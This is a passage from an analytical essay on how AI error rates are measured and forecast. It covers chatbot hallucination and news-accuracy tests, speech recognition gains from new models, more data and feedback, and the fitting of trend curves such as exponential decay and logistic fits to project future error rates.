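| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Three sets chosen to be difficult | About 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Conversations in which users had reported errors | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

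The December result comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which also reports error rates below 1% in each of five fields, including law and finance, when the model could search the web. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, reports a larger improvement, with 30% fewer answers containing errors than GPT-5.1, but that test used the maximum reasoning effort, which most everyday questions probably don't get.

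OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes three test sets: prompts that depend heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI states that the results do not reflect how common errors are in ChatGPT. It also counted answers with any factual error, whereas it had previously counted only those with major errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, use only flagged conversations.

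Testing on flagged conversations can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each make errors in 10% of all conversations, independently of each other. If the test consists of conversations in which users reported the old model's errors, the old model originally failed in all of them, and the new model will fail in about 10%. That looks like a 90% improvement, although the two models are equally reliable. OpenAI collected its cases from several earlier models and reran the models it compares, so the real bias is probably much smaller. The bias is still a reason not to multiply the published reductions together. Taking 30% and then 60% off the 4.8% would give 1.3%, but those reductions were measured from different starting models and on different prompts.

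OpenAI has a method that could supply the missing figures. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took recent ChatGPT conversations without users' identities, had the new model write a new final answer for each, and labelled the results automatically to estimate how often the model would give unsafe or deceptive answers. If OpenAI did the same for factual errors with every release, using the same grader, it would produce a series of error rates for real use. The prompts would still change over the years, so OpenAI would also have to hold the mix of conversations fixed.

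### Answers about the news

Independent tests of chatbots have concentrated on news. In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which its journalists graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about current events. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the test with 22 member organisations in 18 countries, including the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports significant problems in 45% of about 3,000 answers.

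In the BBC's own part of the second round, the share fell from 51% to 37%. This is a better comparison than the overall fall from 51% to 45%, because the second round covered 14 languages and many more newsrooms. Journalists also marked answers down for missing or misleading sources, so the 45% isn't a factual error rate. Sourcing problems were the most common fault and were serious in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems.

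NewsGuard's audits point the other way. Each month its analysts chose ten false claims that were circulating online and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to spread it. This makes 300 prompts. NewsGuard's comparison of August 2024 with August 2025 gives these results:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
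|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

Both false and correct answers became more common, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. The rise in false answers is probably not due to chance. If all the responses were independent, the standard error of the 17-point difference would be about 3.5 points. Responses to the same claim are probably correlated, and a correlation of 0.1 would double the standard error to 7 points, but the rise would still be more than two standard errors.

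These prompts aren't typical of what people ask. A third of them are written as a propagandist might write them, and all of them concern something false. The 35% therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots answer ordinary questions wrongly, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's much lower rates.

### How refusals change the error rate

If a chatbot declines a share a of the questions, and a share w of its actual answers are wrong, then

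error rate = (1 − a) × w

In NewsGuard's 2024 audit, chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts and answered 18% wrongly, so 26% of the answers they gave (18/69) were wrong. If they had answered every prompt in 2025 and the same share of answers had been wrong, the error rate would have been 26%, but it was 35%. By this calculation, the end of refusals accounts for 8 points of the 17-point rise, and less reliable answers for the other 9.

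But the questions that chatbots used to decline were probably the harder ones. If chatbots got 55% of those wrong and did as well as before on the rest, the overall error rate would also be 35%. The audit's results fit both explanations, so they don't show that chatbots became less reliable on the questions they had always answered.

Whether users were better off depends on how harmful a false answer is. If each correct answer counts as +1, each refusal as 0 and each false answer as −k, the total per 100 prompts went from 51 − 18k to 65 − 35k, which is an improvement only if k is below 14/17, or about 0.8. If repeating a false claim does at least as much harm as correcting one does good, the chatbots got worse.

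The same effect can make a model appear to improve. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without web search:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model's error rate is about a third of the older one's, mainly because it learned when to decline, though it gets slightly fewer questions right. Extending this fall towards zero would mean predicting a chatbot that hardly ever answers, unless its knowledge also improved. Developers can also reverse the change in an update. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, the error rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%, while right answers fell from 46% to 44% and refusals from 5% to 4%.

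Some published "hallucination rates" leave out the questions that a model gets right. According to the newsletter karozieminski, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% on a test by Artificial Analysis, while setting an accuracy record with 57% of answers right. The 86% applies only to the other 43% of questions, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer 6%. A model that learns the answers to half the questions it used to get wrong, and still guesses at the rest, may show no improvement on this measure.

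Requiring a strict answer format can also discourage a model from declining. OpenAI asked GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 questions about charts after removing the charts. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 88.8% of cases, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. With looser instructions, the rates were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 following the formatting instruction more strictly, which leaves no room to point out that the chart is missing. Over the same period, the share of deceptive answers in real traffic, which include invented facts, fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

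### Web search, harder questions and stricter graders

Web search lowers chatbots' error rates on some tests and raises them on others. On a public set of requests for biographies, the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 3.7% of claims wrong without search (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% with it (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Most pages about a well-known person are roughly right, so looking things up helps. When a false story is new, the first pages about it may be the ones spreading it. NewsGuard gives this as a main reason for the rise in errors in its audits. In 2024 many chatbots had no live search and would say their knowledge ended at a certain date. A year later they searched the web and sometimes repeated what propaganda sites had published.

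Harder questions also raise the error rate. People who trust a chatbot with a recipe may later ask it about their tax return. The false claims NewsGuard tests chatbots with also change every month, and some are more convincing than others.

A better grader can raise the measured error rate even if the answers stay the same. If 5% of claims are wrong and the grader misses 40% of them, the measured rate is 3%. With a grader that misses only 10%, it is 4.5%.

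None of these chatbot tests has a human baseline. People checked OpenAI's grader and marked the chatbots' answers in the broadcasters' test, but nobody gave people the same questions and graded their answers the same way. A newsroom could do this fairly cheaply by having reporters answer the questions with a search engine and mixing their answers with the chatbots' before grading. It would also need to set a time limit for each question.

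## What lowers error rates in production

Speech developers have published good evidence on what lowered error rates and by how much. Google and Amazon have described changes to products in daily use, and Microsoft measured the effect of nearly every part of its 2016 research system.

### New kinds of model

In August 2012, Google began using neural networks to recognise speech on Android phones. *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012) reports that this reduced errors by over 20%. In early 2017, according to VentureBeat, the Google engineer Jeff Dean credited neural networks with cutting errors by more than 30%. Slides from Google give the same figure for deep recurrent networks.

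That may explain why the 30% cut is so much smaller than the fall from 23% to 4.9% that Google announced for 2013 to 2017. The 30% could be the effect of the networks alone, while the larger fall would include everything else that changed, possibly the test as well. A 30% cut is about 0.5 halvings of the error rate and the announced fall is about 2.2, so the networks would account for roughly a quarter of it.

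In 2015, Google switched its voice search to a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier sounds to later ones (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015, *Google voice search*). The new network was more accurate, especially in noise, but training had led it to delay its output by about 0.3 seconds to take in more speech. Users would have noticed the delay, so the engineers trained the network to produce output sooner.

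Microsoft's figures for Switchboard give the most detailed breakdown. Xiong and colleagues started with an early type of neural network that had a word error rate of 13.4% and reduced the rate to 5.8%.

| Change | WER afterwards | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early neural network | 13.4% | |
| Adapting to each speaker | 11.5% | 14% |
| Sequence training | 10.2% | 11% |
| Newer type of network | 8.6% | 16% |
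| Neural language models | 6.6% | 23% |
| Combining several recognisers | 5.8% | 12% |

The system adapted to each speaker by summarising their voice in 100 numbers, which it gave to the network along with the audio. The network first learned to identify the speech sound in each short slice of audio. In sequence training, it then learned to make the correct string of words more probable than all the other strings that could have produced the recording. The newer network had 49 layers and used a design developed for recognising images.

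The language models made the largest difference. For each stretch of speech, the recogniser listed its 500 most probable transcripts, and neural networks trained on text then rescored the list, some processing the words forwards and some backwards. If the system had always picked the most accurate transcript on the list, its WER would have been 2.7%, so most of the correct words were already on the list and the problem was choosing them. In the last step, the system combined the outputs of several complete recognisers by a vote on each word, which usually takes too much computation for a product.

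The split is approximate, since the figures come from several experiments with slightly different settings. It also depends on the order of the steps. Speaker adaptation removed 14% of the early network's errors, but only 10% of the newer one's and 4% of a recurrent one's. The better networks had evidently learned to handle some of the differences between voices without it. Adding up gains measured separately would therefore overstate the total.

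### More training data

A new type of network can be introduced only once, but a developer can keep adding data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured what this achieves. At the Chinese company Baidu, they trained speech recognisers on larger and larger portions of a collection of 11,940 hours, and increased the size of the network along with the data. The error rate followed a power law,

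E = a × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data, a is a constant and b sets how steeply errors fall. For speech, b was 0.299. Tenfold data multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.3) = 0.50, so halving the errors takes about ten times the data.

This can produce a steady trend over time. Suppose a developer's data grows tenfold every two years. After t years it has grown by a factor of 10^(t/2), and the error rate has been multiplied by

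(10^(t/2))^(−0.3) = 10^(−0.15t) ≈ 2^(−t/2)

The error rate therefore halves every two years as long as the data keeps growing at that pace. If growth slows to tenfold every five years, the error rate halves only every five years, and a forecast from the earlier trend will be too optimistic. A company that collects the same number of hours every year improves much more slowly. If its first year's data gives an error rate of 10%, it reaches 5% in year 10 and 2.5% in year 100.

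Hestness and colleagues found the same slope for two quite different designs of speech network. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, so it had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. With b = 0.3, a design that removes 20% of errors does as much as doubling the data. The slope did differ between tasks. For translation b was 0.128, so halving the errors would take about 225 times the data. The slope even differed between two ways of counting errors on the same photographs. With ten times the data, the classifier's first guess was wrong half as often, but all of its first five guesses were wrong only a third as often.

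The power law also doesn't hold at either extreme of data size. With very little data a model can only guess, and with a great deal it approaches the error floor. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) includes the floor in the usual way, as a constant added to the power law. If the floor is 2%, the starting error rate is 10%, and each tenfold increase in data halves the part above the floor, the error rate falls to 6%, then 4%, then 3%. Successive tenfold increases therefore cut the total error rate by 40%, 33% and 25%.

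IBM trained its 2015 speech recogniser on 1,975 hours of audio, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours in 2022, and Alibaba used about 20 million hours for the main training stage of a recogniser described in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026). Across these three systems, training data grew about tenfold every 2.7 years. The 29-fold increase from Whisper to Alibaba's model should remove 64% of errors if b = 0.3. On the Artificial Analysis index, the share of words transcribed wrongly fell by 59%, from 4.1% for the 2022 version of Whisper to 1.7% for the leader in November 2026, also from Alibaba.

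The close agreement is partly luck, because the models differ in much more than data. In Microsoft's 2016 system, where only the data changed, going from 300 to 2,000 hours of speech should have removed 43% of errors, but it removed 14% on Switchboard (7.7% to 6.6%) and 26% on CallHome (17.0% to 12.5%). Hestness and colleagues had enlarged the network as they added data and had used no separate language model. Microsoft's language models probably already provided some of the information that the extra speech would have added.

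Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test in *OWLS*, training 13 models on up to 360,000 hours of recordings in 150 languages. When they kept model size fixed and added more of the same mixture of recordings, the gains soon ran out. Adding 180,000 hours from a new source brought large improvements again, including in Korean, Polish and Dutch, where progress had stalled. The number of hours is therefore a poor guide by itself to how much a model will improve. A company that records another million hours of the same customers making the same requests should expect little improvement.

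Larger models also made fewer errors, but the gains shrank as the models grew. On six English tests, the average error rate fell from 12.1% to 6.3% as the models grew from 0.25 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each doubling in size removed about 16% of errors up to 2 billion parameters, but only about 5% from 2 to 9 billion. Of Alibaba's two Fun-ASR models from 2025, the one with 7.7 billion parameters made 19% fewer errors on realistic recordings than the one with 0.8 billion, or about 6% fewer per doubling.

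Data growth may now be slowing too. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* described a training collection of "tens of millions" of hours in September 2025, and Alibaba's reports of September and October 2026 use the same phrase for its successors. Another tenfold increase from 20 million hours would require 200 million. Google once said it received tens of thousands of hours of speech a day. At 50,000 hours a day, collecting 200 million hours would take about 11 years.

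### Transcripts made by machines

Paying people to transcribe 20 million hours of audio was too expensive, so developers used existing recognisers for most of it. Training a model on another model's transcripts can lower error rates even though the transcripts contain mistakes, and *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) compares the gains to a free lunch. Google's voicemail service used older statistical models until 2015, when the company rebuilt it with recurrent networks. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) describes how engineers transcribed donated voicemails with an improved recogniser, trained the language model on the results, and repeated the process on the same voicemails. The error rate fell by about half, although the new networks account for part of the improvement.

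The method can also reinforce a fault. Google's recogniser sometimes mistook speech for noise and stopped transcribing for several seconds. The next round of training included transcripts with those gaps, which taught it to skip even more.

*Pseudo2Real* (2025) tested two small versions of Whisper on African-accented English. Training on machine-made transcripts lowered the average word error rate (WER) by 17.2 percentage points for the smallest version and 7.7 for the next size up, but left it at 89.3% and 47.2%. To estimate the effect of the transcripts' systematic mistakes, the paper compared a model trained on human transcripts with one trained on machine transcripts of the same speech, and applied the difference between their weights as a correction. This reduced the WER to 57.7% and 45.0%. For the smallest version, the correction lowered the WER by more than the original training had.

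Alibaba used a second speech recogniser to check machine-made transcripts when training the model in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026). For the third of six training stages, which used about a million hours of speech, the second recogniser transcribed the speech again, and the developers discarded every recording where the two transcripts differed by more than 30%. This removes careless transcripts, but it can't catch mistakes that both recognisers make, and it probably also removes some of the most difficult speech, which the model most needs for training.

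### Recognisers built on language models

In the newest speech recognisers, a small adapter converts the encoded sound into a form that a large language model can process, and that model produces the transcript. It uses information learned from text, such as which of two identical-sounding names belongs to a company. It can also take written instructions, such as to leave out "um" or to use what the speakers said earlier.

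On Alibaba's six realistic test sets, the company's Fun-ASR recogniser, which uses a language model, had an average error rate of 7.6%, compared with 10.9% for its earlier Paraformer-v2, which does not. That 30% reduction is about the size of the gain that Google attributed to neural networks, but it includes the effect of more data, and Alibaba chose the tests. Kimi-Audio, which also uses a language model, had a lower error rate than Fun-ASR on a public benchmark of clean audiobook readings (1.3% against 1.6%), but its error rate on the realistic sets was 13.5%.

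These recognisers are especially likely to invent text in heavy noise, where they often write long, repetitive passages, as *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes. Its developers reduced this by training on real noisy recordings. Alibaba mixed 110,000 hours of clean speech with recorded noise and measured the result in 11 kinds of place:

| Place | WER before noise training | WER after |
|---|---|---|
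| Supermarket | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Dinner | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Canteen | 20.7% | 20.3% |
| Pedestrian street | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Average of all 11 | 13.3% | 11.6% |

The average error rate fell by 13%, but it fell by 38% in supermarkets and not at all on pedestrian streets, so a product's gain would depend on where its customers talk. Better microphones and software that removes noise before recognition should help in the same places. Alibaba's error rates ranged from about 6% in meetings to 20% in canteens, which suggests how much cleaner sound might reduce errors, although people also talk about different things in those places.

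*NIM4-ASR* (2026) argues that developers have to change how the parts are trained together, because larger language models alone will not solve such problems. Its 2.3-billion-parameter model set records on several benchmarks.

### Learning from use

Once a product has users, its failures show developers what to improve. A user who changes a word after dictating has in effect given them a corrected transcript for free. In *The Gift of Feedback*, Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023) tried to use these corrections at Google without collecting anyone's recordings. Each phone trained a copy of the speech recogniser on its own user's corrections and sent only the changes to the model's weights to Google's servers, which combined them.

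Training on every user edit quickly made the recogniser much worse, because many users had changed their minds about what to write and the edited text no longer matched the sound. The researchers therefore used only edits that contained one of 241 new or topical words that the recogniser was likely to miss, such as the name of the footballer Mbappé. On sentences with these words, read by a computer voice, the word error rate fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. On ordinary speech it rose from 4.4% to 4.6%, because the network had begun to lose some of what it had learned earlier. Averaging the new network with the old one brought the rate on ordinary speech back to 4.4% and kept the gain on the listed words.

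An 8% improvement on rare words, and none overall, is modest for such a complicated method. In the same study, simply retraining on more speech of the right kind cut the overall error rate from 4.4% to 3.5%. Corrections are useful mainly because language changes. Without them or another source of new words, a recogniser's error rate would slowly rise as people began to talk about things that were not in its training data.

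Amazon reported larger effects for its assistant Alexa, but on a different kind of error. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that learns from customers rephrasing failed requests. If many customers succeed with the same rephrasing, Alexa can make the substitution itself. In live trials that compared customers on the new system with customers on the old one, this cut failures by more than 30% on the requests it rewrote. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) describes a version that Amazon refreshed daily in 11 regional markets. Over nearly six weeks, it reduced failures by up to 31%, and by 26% in English. In one example, a customer said "play tokyo take out". The old system had changed this to "play tokyo takedown", while the new one correctly changed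 it to a request for the film track "Towkyo Takeout".

Alexa's speech recogniser made as many errors as before, because the rewriting happened after recognition. The improvement would not have shown up in Alexa's WER, and someone tracking failed requests might have attributed it to better recognition.

Developers can also search for failures without help from users. Alibaba ran unlabelled speech through its recogniser, Fun-ASR, and three others. When the other three nearly agreed but Fun-ASR differed from them by more than 10%, Fun-ASR was probably wrong, so Alibaba added the recording to a set of hard cases. It combined 20,000 of these with 80,000 other examples, including long recordings and cases of invented text, and trained the model on them by rewarding accurate transcripts. Average errors fell by 4% on complete recordings and by 9% when the model transcribed people as they spoke.

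The largest gains come from adapting to a user's personal vocabulary. Hannun cites an experiment in which a recogniser went from catching 2.4% of the names in a user's contact list to 73.5% after training on the list. Fun-ASR adapts without retraining. It makes a quick first transcript, finds similar-sounding entries in the user's word list, and passes them to the language model as suggestions. On a test with many personal names, the share of names it caught rose from 75% to 100%. If names make up 2% of the words somebody dictates, this lowers the overall WER by only half a percentage point, but it prevents errors such as calling the wrong person.

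### How sudden jumps become a smooth line

Most of these improvements arrive as jumps, but published error rates often fall smoothly, partly because companies rarely update all their products at once. Google added neural networks to voicemail three years after adding them to voice search. Voicemail users would have seen little change for years and then half as many errors, while the average error rate across all Google products would have fallen slightly at each launch.

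Suppose an old model has an error rate of 10%, a new one has 5%, and a fifth of the traffic moves to the new model each year. Starting from year 0, the average error rate is 10%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 6% and then 5%, a straight-line decline caused by a single new model. A forecaster who extended the line from the first four points would predict 2% in year 8, but the rate would still be 5% unless another model had arrived by then.

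A company can check for this by plotting the error rate of each version of its software separately. If each version has a constant error rate on the same recordings and only the shares of traffic change, the average will stop falling when the last user has moved to the newest version. Outsiders usually see only the average, but they can at least check whether a successor is already in use elsewhere, as neural networks were in Google's voice search before Google used them for voicemail.

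### Does each further "nine" cost the same?

Engineers often count a system's reliability in nines. Working 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. By his account, Tesla went through two or three nines in his five years there.

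If W is the work that each nine takes, the error rate after an amount of work w is

E = E₀ × 10^(−w/W)

A team that does the same amount of work every year would then have a constant halving time. One nine is 3.3 halvings, so two or three nines in five years means errors halved every six to nine months. That is faster than any of the measured series. The error rate of the best face recognition algorithms halved every 1.1 years between 2013 and 2018, and the speech recognition error rate on Switchboard calls took 26 years to fall tenfold, from 43% to 4.3%. Karpathy was speaking from memory and gave no error rates, so his estimate for Tesla is weak evidence for the rule.

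Microsoft's component figures give some support to the idea that similar amounts of work remove similar shares of the remaining errors. Five pieces of work each removed between 11% and 23% of the remaining errors, with no sign that the later ones achieved less. At that average rate, cutting errors by a factor of ten would take about 14 such steps. However, nobody recorded how much work went into each step, and later ones may have needed more people.

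The rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is compatible with the power law for data if "work" means years of effort, but only while data grows exponentially. With b = 0.3, each nine takes about 2,200 times as much data as the one before. A system that needed 1,000 hours of speech for one nine would need 2.2 million for the next and nearly 5 billion for the one after that. If data grows tenfold every two years, each nine takes 6.7 years. Once that growth slowed, each nine would take longer.

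The rule is harder to believe when failures are rare. In Google's experiment with user corrections, most words that came up at least 100 times in training were fixed completely, while many less frequent words were not. If a word needs about 100 examples, a word that is ten times rarer needs ten times the traffic. The amount of testing needed grows in the same way. To estimate a failure rate to within about 10%, a developer has to see around 100 failures. Patel put the human rate in driving at one mistake per 400,000 miles, so confirming that a car had reached that rate would take 40 million miles, and confirming a rate ten times lower would take 400 million.

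But one improvement can remove many rare failures at once. Noise training helped with every word spoken in a supermarket, including those that occurred only once. Patel raised a similar objection in the interview, arguing that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception. Newer AI models already have a good deal of that, he said, so the next product might reach its first nines with less work. Karpathy was not sure how much such models really provide without extra work.

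In speech recognition, errors in the test's reference transcripts will usually limit measured progress before cost does. If 2% of the reference words are wrong, a recogniser with a 5% error rate can't cut its measured error tenfold, however much its developers spend. The assumption that each tenfold reduction takes equal work is more reasonable for driving, because collisions can be confirmed without a transcript, but only if the fleet and its data keep growing fast enough to find and test the rarer failures.

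## How to fit a trend and read a date from it

To turn a record of error rates into a date, a forecaster chooses comparable measurements, a scale to plot them on and a curve to fit to them. The forecaster then works out when the curve reaches the human baseline and how far off that date could be. The choice of curve can greatly change the answer. For example, Google announced error rates of 23%, 8% and 4.9% for its speech recogniser at two-year intervals. Different curves fitted to these figures give an error rate of zero by 2018, a rate of 0.15% in 2026, or a rate that never falls below 4.1%.

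### Choosing the measurements

A change of test in the middle of a series can look like a change in the speed of progress. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026 it moved to a new set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones, for mostly the same models.

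*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and new tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the differences between the systems were 1.206 times as large on the new tasks, so a tenfold difference on the old tasks became about 16-fold on the new ones. That change alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137. A forecaster who combined old figures for early models with new figures for later ones would see an acceleration that never happened, and multiplying the old figures by a constant wouldn't remove it.

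Measuring several systems on both tests makes it possible to convert one scale to the other, but the conversion is uncertain. With seven systems, the 95% interval for the conversion exponent of 1.206 runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so a tenfold difference on one test could correspond to anything from a 10-fold to a 25-fold difference on the other.

The forecaster also has to decide which systems to include. Many series, including the one for Switchboard telephone calls, keep only results that beat every earlier one. Such a series suits forecasting when any system will reach human level, and it usually looks smoother than the full record. In METR's original trend through 15 record-setting models, release date accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date accounts for only about half of the variation in the main factor behind models' benchmark scores.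 The two studies measure different things, but selecting the record-setters probably explains part of the difference.

The record error rate can also fall when no system improves. Suppose every team's recogniser has a true error rate of 5%, and chance typically moves a measured score by 0.3 percentage points. The best of four teams will score 4.7% on average, and the best of 16 will score 4.5%. A lucky or mistaken result also stays in the series of records permanently. StepAudio 3's 1.7% on the Artificial Analysis index would still count as a record, although the index later listed the product at 2.5%.

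A best-so-far series can instead understate performance if nobody tests the best system. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score at the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it if somebody had tested them.

Companies' own figures have a further bias, because companies choose when to publish. A forecaster can partly correct for this by treating a lack of announcements as evidence. VentureBeat noted that Google announced no new error rate in 2018 or 2019. If Google would have announced any rate at least 30% lower than its last one, its rate must still have been above 3.4% in 2019, whereas extrapolating the trend from 2013 to 2017 gives 2.3%. In the extreme case that the rate hadn't changed since 2017, the halving time from 2013 to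 2019 would be 2.7 years, compared with 1.8 years for the published figures alone.

### Choosing the scale

In a 2017 survey of progress in AI, Sarah Constantin plotted accuracy on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs, and concluded that image recognition was slowing down. She later added a correction. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as a system approaches it. This invented series shows the effect:

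| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | −ln(error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | | 20% | 1.61 |
| 2 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 4 | 95% | 5 | 5% | 3.00 |
| 6 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 3.69 |

Because the error rate halves every two years, the gains in accuracy also halve each time, but the last column rises by 0.69 at every step. When Constantin replotted the ImageNet results this way, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line, with a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. In a follow-up, Constantin plotted results for six sets of images on the same scale. Progress continued on all of them except possibly MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

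Progress on MNIST did slow down. The lowest error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within about five years, then took roughly another 15 to reach 0.21%. A slowdown that is still visible on a logarithmic scale means the halving time got longer, in this case perhaps because some of the digits are illegible.

A logarithmic scale magnifies sampling error at low error rates. A sampling error of 0.3 percentage points is 6% of a 5% error rate but 30% of a 1% error rate. The latest points in a series therefore scatter more, and a fit should give them less weight unless the samples have grown.

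### Choosing the curve

Forecasters mostly use four curves. In the table, E is the error rate after t years, E₀ is today's error rate and T is the target.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption | Years until the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | E = E₀ − bt | The rate falls by the same number of points every year | (E₀ − T)/b |
| Exponential decay | E = E₀ × 2^(−t/H) | The rate falls by the same share every year | H × log₂(E₀/T) |
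| Exponential decay to a floor | E = F + (E₀ − F) × 2^(−t/H) | Only the part above the floor F falls by the same share | H × log₂((E₀ − F)/(T − F)) |
| Logistic | E = 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) | Progress is slow at first, fastest at an error rate of 50%, then slow again | t₀ + ln((1 − T)/T)/k |

A straight line fitted to falling error rates eventually predicts a negative rate, so it can only fit for a while. It can also give a date that is far too late when a system still fails at nearly everything. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives the examples of remote office work and robotics, where a line through AI systems' very low scores might put success decades or centuries away. He argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but not for those it can't do at all.

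We would expect errors to decay exponentially if they follow a power law in the amount of training data and the data grows exponentially. The version with a floor allows for inputs that nobody could get right. Hannun wrote in 2021 that speech recognisers had reached, or would soon reach, the lowest possible error rate on clips of less than ten seconds heard out of context. If the target is at or below the floor, we forecast that the system will never reach it.

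The logistic curve cuts the odds of an error, E/(1 − E), by the same share every year. At an error rate of 5% the odds are 5.3%, so the curve is then almost the same as exponential decay, and recent speech results can't show which of the two is right. The logistic is more useful for a benchmark on which early systems failed nearly every question. (The version in the table starts at 100%, so it doesn't suit word error rates that exceed this.)

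When the ceiling is unknown, a logistic curve and an exponential can fit the same data and give opposite forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) refits METR's 15 record-setting models with a logistic curve and estimates its ceiling from the data. On this curve, growth was fastest in June 2025 and then slowed. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

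That comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted the logarithms of the task lengths, while Ge and colleagues fitted the lengths themselves, which gives the few longest ones most of the influence. Their curve also has one more adjustable parameter. They argue that the data alone can't rule out a plateau, but they don't forecast one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimated task length of about 12 hours for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is above the exponential trend for 2019–2025. The estimate is rough because METR has few tasks that long, but it is evidence against an early plateau.

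An error rate can't fall below zero, but it may level off above that. The data are little help in estimating where it will level off until the error rate is close to that level.

### Google's three figures

Google's figures are for 2013, 2015 and 2017. Between 2013 and 2015 the error rate fell by 7.5 points a year, to 8%. A straight line through those two points reaches zero after another 8/7.5 = 1.07 years, or about 13 months. A line through the 2013 and 2017 points also reaches zero about 13 months after its last point, in mid-2018.

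Exponential decay through the first and last points has a halving time of

H = 4 / log₂(23/4.9) = 1.8 years

and predicts 0.15% for 2026. It doesn't fit the middle point well, since it gives 10.6% for 2015 instead of 8%.

Decay to a floor fits all three points. For three equally spaced error rates E₁, E₂ and E₃, the floor is

F = (E₁E₃ − E₂²) / (E₁ + E₃ − 2E₂) = (23 × 4.9 − 8²) / (23 + 4.9 − 2 × 8) = 4.1%

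The curve fits perfectly because it has three adjustable numbers and there are only three points, so the fit is no evidence for the floor. Rounding alone moves the floor noticeably, to 3.7% if the 8% was really 8.5%.

| Curve | Fitted to | Reaches 1% | Prediction for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2013 and 2015 | 2016 | Below zero |
| Exponential decay | 2013 and 2017 | 2021 | 0.15% |
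| Logistic | 2013 and 2017 | 2021 | 0.10% |
| Decay to a floor | All three | Never | 4.1% |

In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had an error rate of 2.6% on the Artificial Analysis index, and its streaming version had 4.0%. The 2.6% is about 17 times what the exponential curve predicted, but well below the supposed floor. The streaming rate is close to the floor, and voice search also used streaming, but the match may be a coincidence because the recordings are different. 9to5Google's *Google's speech recognition is now almost as accurate as humans* (2017) reports that Google's earlier rate came from real search data, which the index doesn't include.

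Google's series may never get a direct successor. Google changed its voice search in October 2025 to find answers directly from the sound without transcribing it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Voice Search Now Powered By Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)* (2025), so there is no transcript in which to count word errors. Google Research's *Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)* describes another way to measure the effect of errors, in which raters compared the search results for human transcripts of spoken queries with the results for a recogniser's transcripts.

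### Putting an interval around the forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a method for technology costs that also works for error rates. It treats the logarithm of the error rate, y = ln E, as a random walk with drift:

y(next) = y(now) + μ + n

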